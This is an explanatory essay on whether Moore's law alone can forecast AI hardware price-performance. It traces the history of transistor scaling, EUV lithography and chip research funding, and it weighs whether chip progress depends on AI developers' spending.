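# Does Moore's Law Set the Pace of AI Hardware Progress?

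## Moore's law, price-performance and what independence from demand would mean

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Transistors are the microscopic switches in processors and memory, and their number per chip was already growing exponentially in the early 1960s, half a century before AI developers bought chips in any quantity. Those developers now buy millions of accelerators, which are chips built or adapted to run AI calculations. The best known are Nvidia's datacenter GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units). AI forecasters have to estimate how much computing a dollar will buy in five or ten years, and many start from Moore's law. They disagree about whether the estimate also requires forecasting what AI developers will spend.

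### What Moore claimed

The original claim was about cost. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore, who ran research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, reasoned that putting more components on one piece of silicon spreads the cost of the silicon and its package over more of them. Past some point, though, the cost per component rises again, because larger circuits are more likely to contain defects and the yield (the share of chips that work) falls. So at any given time, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the manufacturing cost per component, and 65,000 in 1975, which amounts to a doubling every year. He had little evidence for this projection, having drawn a line through five points, according to the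 Computer History Museum's short online history, *1965*.

Ten years later the trend had held, and Moore, by then at Intel, analyzed its causes in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (Moore, 1975). Annual doubling since the first planar transistor of 1959 implied a 65,000-fold increase. Moore attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips and about 32 to finer lines. He attributed the remaining factor of roughly 100 to what he called circuit and device cleverness, which mostly meant wasting less of the surface on isolation and wiring. He thought cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Without further gains of this kind, he expected growth to slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, which is what people now call Moore's law.

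Moore thought the doubling depended on engineering work that had to be worth its cost, which required customers willing to pay for the chips. In 1965 he wrote that manufacturers could raise yields "as high as is economically justified", with engineering effort and no new science. In 1975 he expected defects to keep falling for as long as the economic benefit justified the work. The Computer History Museum describes a different mechanism. It calls the prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy, because engineers took the schedule as a target and organised their work to meet it. Customer demand and an industry keeping to its own timetable would both produce a straight line on a logarithmic chart, which is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle.

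Manufacturers deliver the doublings through successive generations of manufacturing technology, called process nodes. One example is the 3-nanometre node of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced AI chips. The newest nodes in volume production are called the leading edge.

### Why a transistor count is not a speed

For about three decades, more transistors meant faster processors because of Dennard scaling, a regularity separate from Moore's law. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) worked out what happens when every dimension of a transistor and its voltages are divided by a factor κ, and the concentration of doping atoms in the silicon is multiplied by κ. The electric field inside the device stays the same. Each circuit switches κ times as fast, draws 1/κ² of the power and occupies 1/κ² of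 the area. Power per square millimetre therefore does not change, so the smaller circuits are no harder to cool.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) gives 1.4 as the typical κ from one generation to the next. Since 1.4² is about 2, each generation put twice as many logic gates on a chip of roughly the same size and cost, made each gate 1.4 times as fast, and left total power unchanged, so buyers got more speed per dollar.

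Dennard scaling depended on voltages continuing to fall, which they could not do indefinitely. Dennard and colleagues had themselves noticed that transistors do not turn off more sharply as they shrink. Lowering the voltage at which a transistor switches on therefore lets more current leak through when it is supposed to be off. Once designers could no longer cut voltages in step with dimensions, extra transistors produced extra heat, and the National Research Council put the physical limit of air cooling at about 130 watts per processor. Dennard scaling slowed markedly from about 2007 and had almost stopped by 2012.

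Transistor counts kept rising after that, but ordinary processors nearly stopped getting faster. Jeffrey Dean of Google reports in *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture and Chip Design* (2019) that general-purpose processors doubled in performance every 1.5 years from 1985 to 2003 and every two years from 2003 to 2010, and that the expected doubling time had since grown to 20 years. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on AI forecasting, concludes that Moore's law does not directly describe performance or cost. Designers can use extra transistors for memory, more processing cores or something else, which may or may not make a given program run faster.

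AI calculations have done much better than ordinary programs because they can use transistors differently. Neural networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, whose parts a chip can compute in parallel, and they tolerate imprecise arithmetic. Engineers measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), but a FLOP/s figure means little without the number format, which is the number of bits that represent each number (64 in FP64, 32 in FP32, and so on through FP16 and FP8 to FP4). Because neural networks tolerate imprecision, they can use short formats, which need far less circuitry. By Dean's count, the core of an FP32 multiplier takes 576 adder circuits and that of an FP16 multiplier takes 121, while bfloat16, a 16-bit format that Google designed for neural networks, needs only 64. A designer who moves to a shorter format can therefore fit several times as many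 multipliers into the same silicon without a new process node.

### Why a transistor count is not a price

A denser chip can cost more to make. Hennessy (2020), in a slide on Intel processors, noted that progress in cost per transistor was slowing even faster than progress in transistor counts, because of the cost of fabrication plants. An accelerator also contains high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. A step called advanced packaging joins the memory and processor in one module (TSMC's version is called CoWoS). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, includes the processor, HBM, packaging and smaller items such as the board and final assembly in an accelerator's manufacturing cost, but excludes the datacenter's networking, cooling and buildings. HBM is the most expensive component, according to Epoch AI's *What you need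 to know about AI chips* (2026). A memory shortage can therefore raise the cost of an accelerator even as its processor gets cheaper.

Price also depends on the seller's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after the cost of making the product. That margin can change even when manufacturing stays the same.

Multiplying these pieces together gives price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of purchase price buys:

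**FLOP/s per dollar = (transistors per mm² of silicon) × (FLOP/s per transistor) × (mm² per dollar of total manufacturing cost) × (manufacturing cost ÷ price)**

The square millimetres measure the area of the processor silicon. The equation is true by definition, because the transistors, square millimetres and manufacturing dollars all cancel. We can use it to see which factor a change came from.

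| Factor | What moves it | Does Moore's law describe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per mm² | New process nodes | Yes |
| FLOP/s per transistor | Chip design, clock speed, number format | No |
| mm² per dollar of manufacturing cost | Fabrication costs, yield, HBM, packaging | No, though Moore's 1965 argument included chip cost |
| Manufacturing cost ÷ price | The seller's gross margin | No |

The first row needs two qualifications. Moore counted transistors per chip, and part of the growth he described came from making chips larger, which adds both transistors and cost without raising density. His 1965 version was about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least, so it was in effect a claim about transistors per dollar, the first and third factors multiplied together. The version people quote today, a doubling every two years, leaves out cost.

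A hypothetical example shows how transistor density and FLOP/s per dollar can grow by different amounts. Suppose a new node doubles transistor density, but more expensive fabrication and memory reduce the silicon that each manufacturing dollar buys by a quarter. Designers halve the length of the number format, which doubles the FLOP/s per transistor. Demand exceeds supply, so the seller raises its gross margin from 50% to 75%, which halves the ratio of cost to price. Multiplying these factors gives 2 × 0.75 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, so the buyer gets 50% more FLOP/s per dollar, but in a less precise format.

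The price-performance of real accelerators also diverges from the transistor count. Nvidia's flagship AI chip cost $5,700 in 2016 (the P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (the H100), but Epoch AI estimates that the H100 does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Six years of Moore's law would give an eightfold increase in transistors. The number format behind the seventeenfold figure isn't specified, so some of the gain may come from using numbers with fewer bits. Such gains are running out, since common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

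Price-performance is still not the quantity of computing that AI developers end up with. That takes a second identity:

**Compute bought = spending × price-performance**

Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. It also estimates that performance per dollar has doubled every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or grown about 1.3-fold a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives spending growth of about 1.9-fold a year. This figure is rough because the two rates cover different periods, but it suggests that higher spending has lately contributed more to the growth of AI compute than better chips have.

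### Three claims that sound alike

When somebody writes that Moore's law is sufficient for forecasting AI hardware, the sentence can carry any of three claims.

The predictive claim is that extrapolating Moore's law gives roughly the right price-performance. A forecaster can defend it by pointing to past accuracy, without explaining why the trend has been steady.

The causal claim is that what drives Moore's law does not depend on AI spending, so chips would have improved just as fast if AI developers had bought none. The past accuracy of Moore's law cannot establish this, because nobody has observed how chips would have improved without those purchases.

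The quantity claim is that Moore's law fixes how much compute AI developers get. The second identity counts against it, because budgets can grow at any rate. *How AI Chips Are Made* (Grunewald and Phenicie) cites an Epoch AI analysis that attributes about 40% of the growth in training compute to using more chips, 33% to longer training runs and only 27% to better chips. Still, writers can easily make the claim without noticing when they move from "chips improve on schedule" to "AI compute grows on schedule".

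The predictive claim can be true while the other two are false. For example, transistor density might double every two years for eight years, with price-performance rising exactly in step, for a gain of 16 times. A forecaster who extrapolated that trend at the start would be right. But suppose phone makers lost interest in new process nodes halfway through, and AI developers' orders paid for the remaining ones. Without those orders, density would have doubled only once in the last four years, and the total gain would have been 8 times. The causal claim would then be false, and the forecaster would have been right partly because AI demand arrived when it did. The quantity claim would also be false, because the amount of compute a developer buys depends on its budget too. By the end of the period, a developer with a flat budget would be buying 16 times as much compute a year, and a rival that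 had raised its budget tenfold would be buying 160 times as much.

Conversely, factories might keep to their timetable whatever AI developers do, while a surge of AI orders lets chip sellers raise their margins. The causal claim would then be true even though the price forecast was wrong.

### Who bought the chips

The causal claim looks more plausible in some periods than in others, because the customers have changed. In 1965, integrated circuits went into military systems and the Apollo programme, and Moore reported that most commercial computer makers were designing or starting to produce machines that used them. Personal computers later became the mass market, and smartphones joined them after 2007. Gamers paid for the development of the GPU, a chip that draws images by doing many simple calculations at once.

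AI initially used hardware built for other purposes. Researchers had found that gaming GPUs could do general arithmetic, and in 2012 AlexNet, a neural network trained on such cards, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest. Dean reports that its error rate was 16%, compared with more than 25% for earlier winners. At about the same time, Google's engineers calculated that running their improved speech recognition on ordinary processors would require doubling the number of computers in the company's datacenters, so they designed the TPU instead. Dedicated AI hardware dates from about 2016, when Nvidia also released the P100.

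Mass purchases of AI chips came later still, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that growth in the capacity added each quarter reached roughly sixfold in 2023. By late 2025 the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips in total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that buyers spent tens of billions of dollars a quarter on them. AI spending can therefore have had almost no effect on Moore's law for most of its history, and only data from the last few years can show whether that has changed.

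### Three positions

The first position is that chip progress follows a trend set long before AI demand mattered, so forecasters can project the price-performance of AI hardware without modelling that demand.

Opponents of the view that hardware progress is independent of demand reply that progress depends on research funding and production volume, and that AI now accounts for a growing share of both. They argue that a projection that ignores AI spending will therefore be wrong when that spending changes.

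A third view is that transistor scaling accounts for only part of the gain in FLOP/s per dollar, and that the rest comes from chip design, number formats, memory, packaging and profit margins. If so, even a perfect forecast of Moore's law would not be enough to predict the price-performance of AI hardware.

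## The case that chip progress runs independently of AI demand

People who project AI hardware from Moore's law without modelling AI spending usually argue that AI demand cannot have caused improvements that came before it, and that whatever did cause them is still at work. *The Transistor Cliff*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Asterisk, treats chip progress as an input to AI and examines what happens to AI if Moore's law ends.

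### The customers changed and the doubling went on

The US government was the first large buyer of integrated circuits. *Robert Noyce and Fairchild Semiconductor, 1957–1968* (Berlin, 2001) puts the government's share of the market at 100% in 1962, 72% in 1965 and 37% in 1968. Commercial computer makers took its place. In the 1970s the microprocessor and DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, a computer's standard working memory) became the industry's most important products. Moore had not known about either in 1965. Personal computers and then smartphones followed.

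Transistor counts rose exponentially under all of these customers. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, plotted the density of 43 DRAM chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that it doubled about every 26 months. According to the Asterisk essay, the number of transistors per chip was still doubling about every two years in 2023. Because the trend outlasted the industry's first customer, which was for a while its only one, it does not appear to depend on AI, the newest.

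The early record is less complete than this suggests. Mollick points out that Moore's 1975 chart contains no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that he plotted only products close to the complexity factories could achieve, and that he had struggled to find any from those years. Mollick thinks production techniques had run ahead of chip designs, and that the chips on sale would have fallen below the trend line. The government's share of purchases roughly halved in the same years. That change may be unrelated to the dip, but because the chart omits those years, it cannot show that progress stayed steady as the market shifted from military to commercial buyers.

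According to Berlin, the commercial market for integrated circuits took longer to develop than Moore and Robert Noyce, Fairchild's general manager, had predicted. Fairchild eventually cut its prices so far that one integrated circuit cost less than the separate components it replaced.

### A timetable the whole industry shared

One explanation for why the trend was so steady under such different buyers is that engineers kept to a timetable because everyone else did. In that case, it would matter little who the buyers were.

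Different companies make the new lithography machines, masks, light-sensitive chemicals and etching tools that a new process node needs. None of these is much use until the others are ready, and work on each has to begin years in advance. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes Moore's law as the common target that lets firms coordinate this work when they can see little of what the others are doing. He argues that even chief executives are largely locked in, because they believe their collaborators and competitors are. Another historian, David Brock, compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the industry's leading institutions in effect passed because it was useful to them.

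If this is right, demand should have only a weak effect on the pace of chip progress. Extra orders would not speed it up much, because a toolmaker that finishes two years early has to wait for everyone else. A bad year for sales would not slow it down much either, because a firm that misses the date falls behind those that meet it.

The industry wrote the timetable into roadmaps. Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, traces them to Intel, which could keep pace with Moore's law only if other companies developed the materials and equipment. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and established first a national and then an international roadmap. The international one, the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), set benchmarks for almost every part of the manufacturing process, and any company, agency or university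 could work towards them. The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), under the engineering society IEEE, replaced it in the mid-2010s.

The independence claim has an even stronger version. The writer Kevin Kelly asks on his website, The Technium, whether such curves are self-fulfilling prophecies or reveal a trend in technology itself. According to Mody, Kelly favours the second answer for Moore's law. On this view, the pace is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, and people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. AI spending would then hardly matter. But this is hard to square with Mody's statement in the same article that firms would have neither the capital nor the incentive to continue if the market for microprocessors disappeared.

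There is better evidence that Moore's Law was self-fulfilling, but only for part of the period. Moore told an interviewer that he doubted anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast, so the forecast cannot explain the doublings up to then. He only later described the law as something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress", in a remark van Gerven quotes in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

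Mollick attributes much of the steadiness of chip progress from about 1980 to foreign competition. Manufacturers had settled on a few standard products and processes, which made it easier for new firms to enter, and DRAM came to drive the industry. Demand for DRAM was "almost bottomless", and producers typically could not meet it. On this account, the pace became fixed while manufacturers could sell nearly everything they made. People also redefined Moore's law to match the results, adopting the 26-month pace only after the industry had settled into it.

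The self-fulfilling thesis explains how hundreds of firms kept to the same schedule, but not who paid them to do so. Lécuyer describes the law as a tool for selling chips and beating rivals. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* also calls it a self-fulfilling prophecy, and partly credits free-market incentives. A shared date is enough to settle when companies will introduce the next node, as long as they all expect to sell the chips they make on it.

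The thesis also implies that long extrapolation is riskier than it looks. Lécuyer dates the end of Intel's dominance to the mid-2010s, around the time the IRDS replaced the ITRS as the industry's roadmap. If Intel and its roadmaps kept chip progress on trend, forecasters now have less reason to expect the trend to continue. Paolo Gargini, who chairs the IRDS, expects lithography to reach its limits around 2029, according to the Asterisk essay.

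### Extreme-ultraviolet lithography

The most concrete evidence that chip progress runs independently of AI demand is the long lead times of chip technologies. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography has the longest on record. Lithography prints a circuit by projecting light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer coated with light-sensitive chemicals. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The industry used light with a wavelength of 436 nanometres in 1984, and EUV machines use 13.5 nanometres. A laser produces EUV light by vaporising 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so mirrors guide it through a vacuum.

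*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) begins in 1981, when American researchers were studying soft X-rays, as extreme ultraviolet light was then called, for microscopes and telescopes. Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT began considering them for chips in 1984. When he presented an image in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe him. That same year, Bell Laboratories proposed a similar project to the US government, and the reviewers replied that silicon circuits would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres. Research therefore began when experts saw no demand for it, and government laboratories did much of the work through the following decade.

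Companies paid for more and more of the later work. VerWey and Hofman (2022), in *Making EUV*, a history that the Dutch machine maker ASML published, record these commitments:

| Year | Commitment | Who made it |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $200 million for research inside the company | Intel |
| 1994 | A national EUV research programme | US Department of Energy |
| 1997 | A European development programme begins | ASML |
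| 2012 | Five years of contributions to ASML's research, in return for shares | Intel, Samsung and TSMC |
| 2018 | Billions for factories and EUV machines | Chipmakers |

American chipmakers also formed a consortium in 1997 to develop the technology with the national laboratories. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*, a profile by the optics society, describes how Intel came to lead the consortium. John Carruthers, Intel's research director, concluded that the company's only viable option was a billion-dollar bet on an industry-wide project. Andy Grove, the chief executive, pounded the table in anger, but he went along because Moore saw no alternative.

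ASML shipped prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines in 2006 and a pre-production machine to Samsung in 2010, but the first product made with EUV, a Samsung phone, didn't go on sale until 2019. The light source was too weak for economical production until engineers got it to 250 watts, enough for 125 wafers an hour, and chipmakers needed one or two nodes to learn how to use the machines. ASML's head of EUV research had once forecast volume production for 2006, and he admitted he was off by 13 years. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* reports that the company spent more than €6 billion on EUV research and development over 17 years.

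The AI chips of 2023 built on this earlier progress. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 on a version of its 5-nanometre node, which Apple had already used for phones. The node went into volume production in 2020, two years before ChatGPT's release, so AI developers' reactions to ChatGPT cannot have influenced its design. The next generation of lithography was also under way before ChatGPT. In March 2022 ASML was planning to ship the first machines with finer optics (a numerical aperture of 0.55, up from 0.33) at the end of 2023, and Yen's *EUV lithography* dates their availability to 2024.

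Even the delay supports the independence argument in one respect. Chipmakers kept shrinking transistors with older machines while they waited, so the trend continued even though the tool meant to sustain it arrived late.

Chip progress in this history still depended on customers. Andrew Hawryluk, who worked on EUV at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, recalls in Hofman's account that the public money was bound to run out and that bringing in industry was "absolutely critical". Intel, Samsung and TSMC invested in ASML in 2012 because they expected to sell the chips that its machines would print, though they probably had phones and ordinary computers in mind. Because lead times are long, today's orders cannot affect today's node, which depends heavily on the sales that chipmakers expected when they committed the money.

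### Hardware that gamers had paid for

Deep learning also began on chips developed without demand from AI buyers. A video game repeats the same short calculation for millions of pixels, and the matrix multiplications in a neural network can be split into many small calculations in much the same way. Researchers could therefore use gaming GPUs once they had software to run general calculations on them.

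AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, trained on two Nvidia GTX 580 cards, a gaming model that cost about $500 when it came out in 2010. Sales to millions of gamers had already covered the cost of designing the processor, so AlexNet's developers paid only the price of a consumer product. This is one of the clearest examples of chip progress running independently of AI demand, because AI purchases were then too small to affect what Nvidia designed or what TSMC built.

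The case is also dated. Graphics mostly uses 32-bit numbers, so a chip designed for games uses silicon for precision that AI does not need. Since the mid-2010s, designers have built accelerators with AI in mind. Those accelerators still benefit from process nodes that phone makers helped to pay for, but gamers no longer pay for the rest of the design. Gamers' earlier purchases are evidence that AI could rely on other buyers' demand, not that chips can progress without any demand.

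### The premise that is missing

Set out in full, the argument from precedence is short:

1. The causes of chip progress up to about 2022 were in place before AI developers bought many chips.
2. Therefore chip progress will continue at about the same pace whatever AI developers buy.

The first statement is well supported. It establishes that AI demand was not needed then. The second is about the future, and it does not follow without a further premise: **the money and coordination behind earlier nodes will keep coming, on the scale that each new node requires, whether or not AI developers buy chips, and additional AI money will not make new nodes arrive sooner.**

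This claim could be wrong in either of two ways. Without AI, progress might slow down because earlier customers might not pay for the next node. Or AI money might speed progress up by paying for more research, so that new nodes arrive sooner.

Past data cannot settle whether new nodes would keep arriving on time without AI demand. Suppose that a new node costs $20 billion to develop and equip, that the cost rises by 30% with each node, and that makers of phones and computers will pay up to $30 billion per node. They will pay for the first node, at $20 billion, and the second, at $26 billion. The third costs $33.8 billion and arrives on time only if somebody else pays the remaining $3.8 billion. A forecaster looking at the first two nodes would see no dependence on AI demand, and would see the same thing if phone and computer makers were willing to pay $300 billion per node.

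Defenders can try to support the premise with history, since the industry has lost its main customer before and another has always appeared. This is a fair reason to think chipmakers are good at finding buyers, but AI developers may well be the buyers they have found this time. If so, the pattern is a reason to expect progress to continue because of AI demand rather than independently of it. To support independence, defenders would need a period in which the old customers stopped growing, no new one arrived, and the doublings continued anyway. The shift from government to computers to phones includes no clear example of this.

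Governments might also sustain chip progress without AI demand, since they supported EUV when its commercial value was in doubt. VerWey describes the United States, Europe and Asia as engaged in "once-in-a-generation" efforts to protect and promote their chip industries, and this public money need not depend on AI sales. But public money for EUV mostly covered early research, and private companies paid to turn the results into working machines and factories. VerWey describes EUV as a technology that American national laboratories pioneered and Intel largely funded. Governments would have to pay a much larger share of the cost than they did for EUV before their funding could make chip progress independent of AI demand.

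### A few years or a few decades

The missing premise matters more the further ahead a forecast extends. The first EUV product came seven years after chipmakers invested in ASML. The wave of AI orders that began in 2023 could hardly have changed the basic technology of nodes that enter production before about 2026 to 2028. A forecaster in 2023 could therefore project transistor density three to five years ahead without modeling AI spending. For spending from the first years of the boom, that three-to-five-year period is now ending.

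Even within those years, demand affects how much of the technology companies build, though not the technology itself. Samsung broke ground on a $6 billion EUV line in 2018, planned to start raising production there in 2020, and said further investment would depend on market circumstances. In 2022, according to Hofman, ASML was trying to increase its output from 40 EUV machines a year to about 60 because customers wanted more than it could make. Demand can therefore change a node's wafer output within about two years, long before it changes what the node can do.

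Long lead times also make a forecast more reliable when demand rises than when it falls. Extra money in 2023 could not compress a decade of work on light sources into a year. But a company that expects fewer orders can postpone a factory or cancel a node fairly quickly. It would be more reluctant to do so after spending most of the development budget, so a node close to production is less likely to be delayed or cancelled than one that exists only on a roadmap.

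Lead times do not make chip progress independent of AI demand over several decades. The nodes of 2040 will depend on machines and factories that companies have mostly not yet paid for, and companies will decide whether to pay based on the customers they expect. Anyone who extends the density trend to 2040 without modelling AI demand is assuming either that other customers will cover the cost or that AI developers will keep buying, and the second assumption is itself a forecast of AI demand.

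## The case that chip progress depends on what buyers spend

Companies that make chips and chipmaking machines pay for most of their research with money from past sales or from investors hoping for future sales. The research produces the next process node, which gives customers a reason to buy again, and their purchases help pay for the node after that. If each node takes more research than the one before, sales have to keep growing for chips to improve at a steady pace. AI developers are now among the industry's largest customers, so by this argument their budgets affect how fast chips improve.

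Economists call progress endogenous when it depends on spending or output within their model, and exogenous when they take it as given. A forecaster who extends Moore's law without modelling demand treats chip progress as exogenous.

The economist Kenneth Flamm argues that a rapidly expanding computer market drove the development of leading-edge manufacturing in the early decades, when DRAM set the pace. The trend held in those years, but the market was growing too.

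Research spending can diverge from sales for a while. A company whose sales stall can spend a larger share of them on research, borrow, or ask a government for help. It cannot raise that share forever, so the argument is stronger over decades than over a few years. The argument also needs evidence that sales affect research spending and that research spending leads to better chips.

### Why a bigger market attracts more research

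A company pays for a discovery once and can then use it in every unit it makes. Suppose a better transistor design costs $3 billion to develop and lets a manufacturer earn an extra $1,000 on each wafer. If the manufacturer expects to sell two million wafers while the design is current, it would lose $1 billion by developing it. If it expects to sell four million, it would gain $1 billion. The design is equally hard to develop in both cases, but it is only worth developing for the larger market. Economists call this effect of market conditions on research induced innovation.

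The effect of buyers' spending on innovation is hard to measure because good products also enlarge their own markets. When sales and research rise together, sales may have paid for the research, the research may have created the sales, or both. Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn avoided this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) by studying medicines. As the American population aged, the number of potential patients grew for some kinds of drug and shrank for others, for reasons unrelated to drug research. More new drugs appeared in the categories whose markets were growing.

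This is good evidence that companies direct research towards larger markets, but it may not fully apply to chips. A drug company can move chemists from one disease to another, so one category can gain while total research stays the same. The chip industry as a whole cannot quickly find twice as many lithography specialists. If AI spending rises suddenly, some of it will go to higher salaries for existing specialists.

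Evidence from many industries also suggests that companies invent more when they spend more on research. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, linked patents to the research budgets of American companies. A company that raised its research spending by 10% typically obtained about 2.6% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8% more by the mid-2010s. They do not claim that the spending caused the patents, though they compared each company with itself over time, which rules out lasting differences between companies as an explanation. More patents do not necessarily mean denser chips, so the second link also needs evidence from semiconductors.

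### Eighteen times the research for the same doubling

The evidence comes mainly from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which estimated that the number of researchers needed to double chip density every two years had grown more than 18-fold since the early 1970s.

Nobody has a count of the people who worked on transistor density, so the 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates one from company accounts. It adds up the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor companies, including Intel, Samsung and Texas Instruments, and 11 makers of chipmaking equipment, then divides the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result, which the paper calls the effective number of researchers, is the number of graduates that the research budget could have hired. It is not a headcount, because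 companies spend part of the budget on machines and materials. Dividing by income corrects for rising pay, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers as long as companies pay them less.

To measure the results of chip research, Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors per chip grew at a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, which means it doubled every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold from 1971 to 2014 while the assumed growth rate stayed the same, so each effective researcher contributed about one eighteenth as much growth in 2014 as in 1971.

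The size of the increase depends on which research counts:

| Research included | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold |
| Each company's spending, weighted by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors | 8-fold |
| The same, with half weight for conglomerates and for newer makers of memory and other specialised chips | 11-fold |
| All spending by chip companies and the semiconductor share of conglomerates' spending, with the same half weights | 26-fold |
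| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold |

The Intel figure mostly reflects Intel's own growth, since Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4% of the industry's research spending. The patent weighting matters because companies diversified. Semiconductors made up 75% of Intel's patents in 1970 and 8% in 2010.

A recalculation on the blog Nintil avoids much of this problem by counting only TSMC and the equipment makers, which do not design processors. Their effective research rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. The blog presents this as confirmation of the working paper's lower estimate, but that estimate covers a period more than twice as long, so Nintil's figure implies faster annual growth, about 10% instead of 5%. The recalculation probably overstates research growth across the industry, because TSMC was still fairly small in 1995.

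Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* that plausible corrections could eliminate the increase in required research. If half of the remaining semiconductor research concerned products such as solar cells and sensors, the estimated increase would fall from eightfold to fourfold. If the most talented people had also left for software and the average researcher produced a quarter as many ideas, there would be no increase. If companies had also become slower and more bureaucratic, the required research would have decreased. They present this as a hypothetical exercise and find it implausible that the required research really stayed constant.

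Only the correction for solar cells and sensors would help forecast how much money chip progress needs. If researchers are weaker and companies slower, the ideas themselves may be no harder to find, but a doubling still costs more because chipmakers have to pay those researchers and run those companies.

Guzey and colleagues also object to how Bloom and colleagues define an idea. Under that definition, a steady flow of ideas raises the transistor count by a steady percentage. If each idea instead added a fixed number of transistors, researchers would have become about 64,000 times more productive since 1971. This objection undermines the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper more than the paper's use in forecasting, because Moore's law is a claim about percentage growth, so forecasts depend on the cost of a doubling.

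### What happens if research stops growing

Bloom and colleagues describe these results with an equation from growth theory:

**g = δ × S × A^(−β)**

Here g is the growth rate of the technology, A is its current level (transistors per chip), S is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as the technology advances. With β above zero, a fixed number of researchers achieve smaller and smaller percentage gains, whereas if β were zero they could keep density doubling every two years forever.

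β follows from how fast research had to grow to keep g steady. When A grows by 35% a year, A^(−β) shrinks by β times 35% a year, and S has to grow at the same rate to compensate. Effective research grew by 6.8% a year, so β is 0.068 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.2. Each doubling therefore takes about 15% more research than the previous one, since 2^0.2 is about 1.15. Over the 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014, the research required for each doubling grew roughly 18-fold.

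By this measure chips are unusually easy to improve, since the same calculation gives a β of 3.4 for the American economy as a whole. Output per researcher fell so quickly in semiconductors because research there grew so quickly. Bloom and colleagues think research probably grew because demand for better chips was strong enough that companies kept adding researchers despite the diminishing returns. That would be induced innovation, but they offer it as a plausible explanation and do not test it.

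Now suppose that sales stop growing and research effort stays flat. With S fixed, growth changes only because A keeps rising. A rises at rate g, so g itself shrinks at the rate β × g, which gives dg/dt = −βg². Solving this from a starting rate g₀ gives:

**g(t) = g₀ ÷ (1 + β × g₀ × t)**

With g₀ = 0.35 and β = 0.2, growth after ten years is 0.35 ÷ 1.7, or about 0.21.

| Years of flat research | Growth rate | Doubling time at that rate | Total gain | Gain if the old rate had continued |
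|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 2.0 years | – | – |
| 5 | 0.26 | 2.7 years | 4.5-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 10 | 0.21 | 3.4 years | 14-fold | 33-fold |
| 20 | 0.15 | 4.8 years | 80-fold | 1,100-fold |

The growth rate declines gradually, but the lost progress accumulates. After ten years, chips have less than half the transistors they would have had on the old trend, and after twenty years they have about 7%.

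Halving research, by contrast, halves growth at once, from 0.35 to about 0.18, because g is proportional to S. Growth then fades from that lower level. The effect would be somewhat smaller if researchers often duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues tested a version in which output rises with S^0.75 instead of S, so halving research would lower growth by about 40%.

Between these cases, research might keep growing but at only 3.5% a year, about half the historical rate. The growth rate of density would then drift towards half its old value, reaching about 0.27 after ten years. If AI money instead made research grow by 14% a year, the growth rate of density would rise to about 0.56 within a decade, and density would double every 15 months.

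The equation leaves out the industry's long lead times, so all these results show changes happening too abruptly. A plateau or a boom would mainly affect nodes that are still years from production.

### Did the research cause the progress?

The equation assumes that research drives progress, but the 18-fold increase in research does not prove it. Someone who thinks chip progress is independent of demand could argue that the pace of doubling may never have depended on the amount of research, since it stayed the same while research rose 18-fold. Engineers might have kept to their shared timetable while companies with rising sales spent more on research because they could afford to. In that case, flat spending might slow progress very little.

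Fort and colleagues similarly argue that the equation can fit any industry in any period, because economists choose β after seeing how research and output moved. They also find that American companies' patents per dollar of research rose between 1977 and 2017, which is hard to reconcile with ideas becoming scarcer everywhere. They did not study transistor density, so chips could be an exception.

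One way to distinguish the two readings would be to check whether density grew more slowly in years when research grew unusually slowly. Bloom and colleagues' calculation cannot be used for this because they assume density grew 35% every year.

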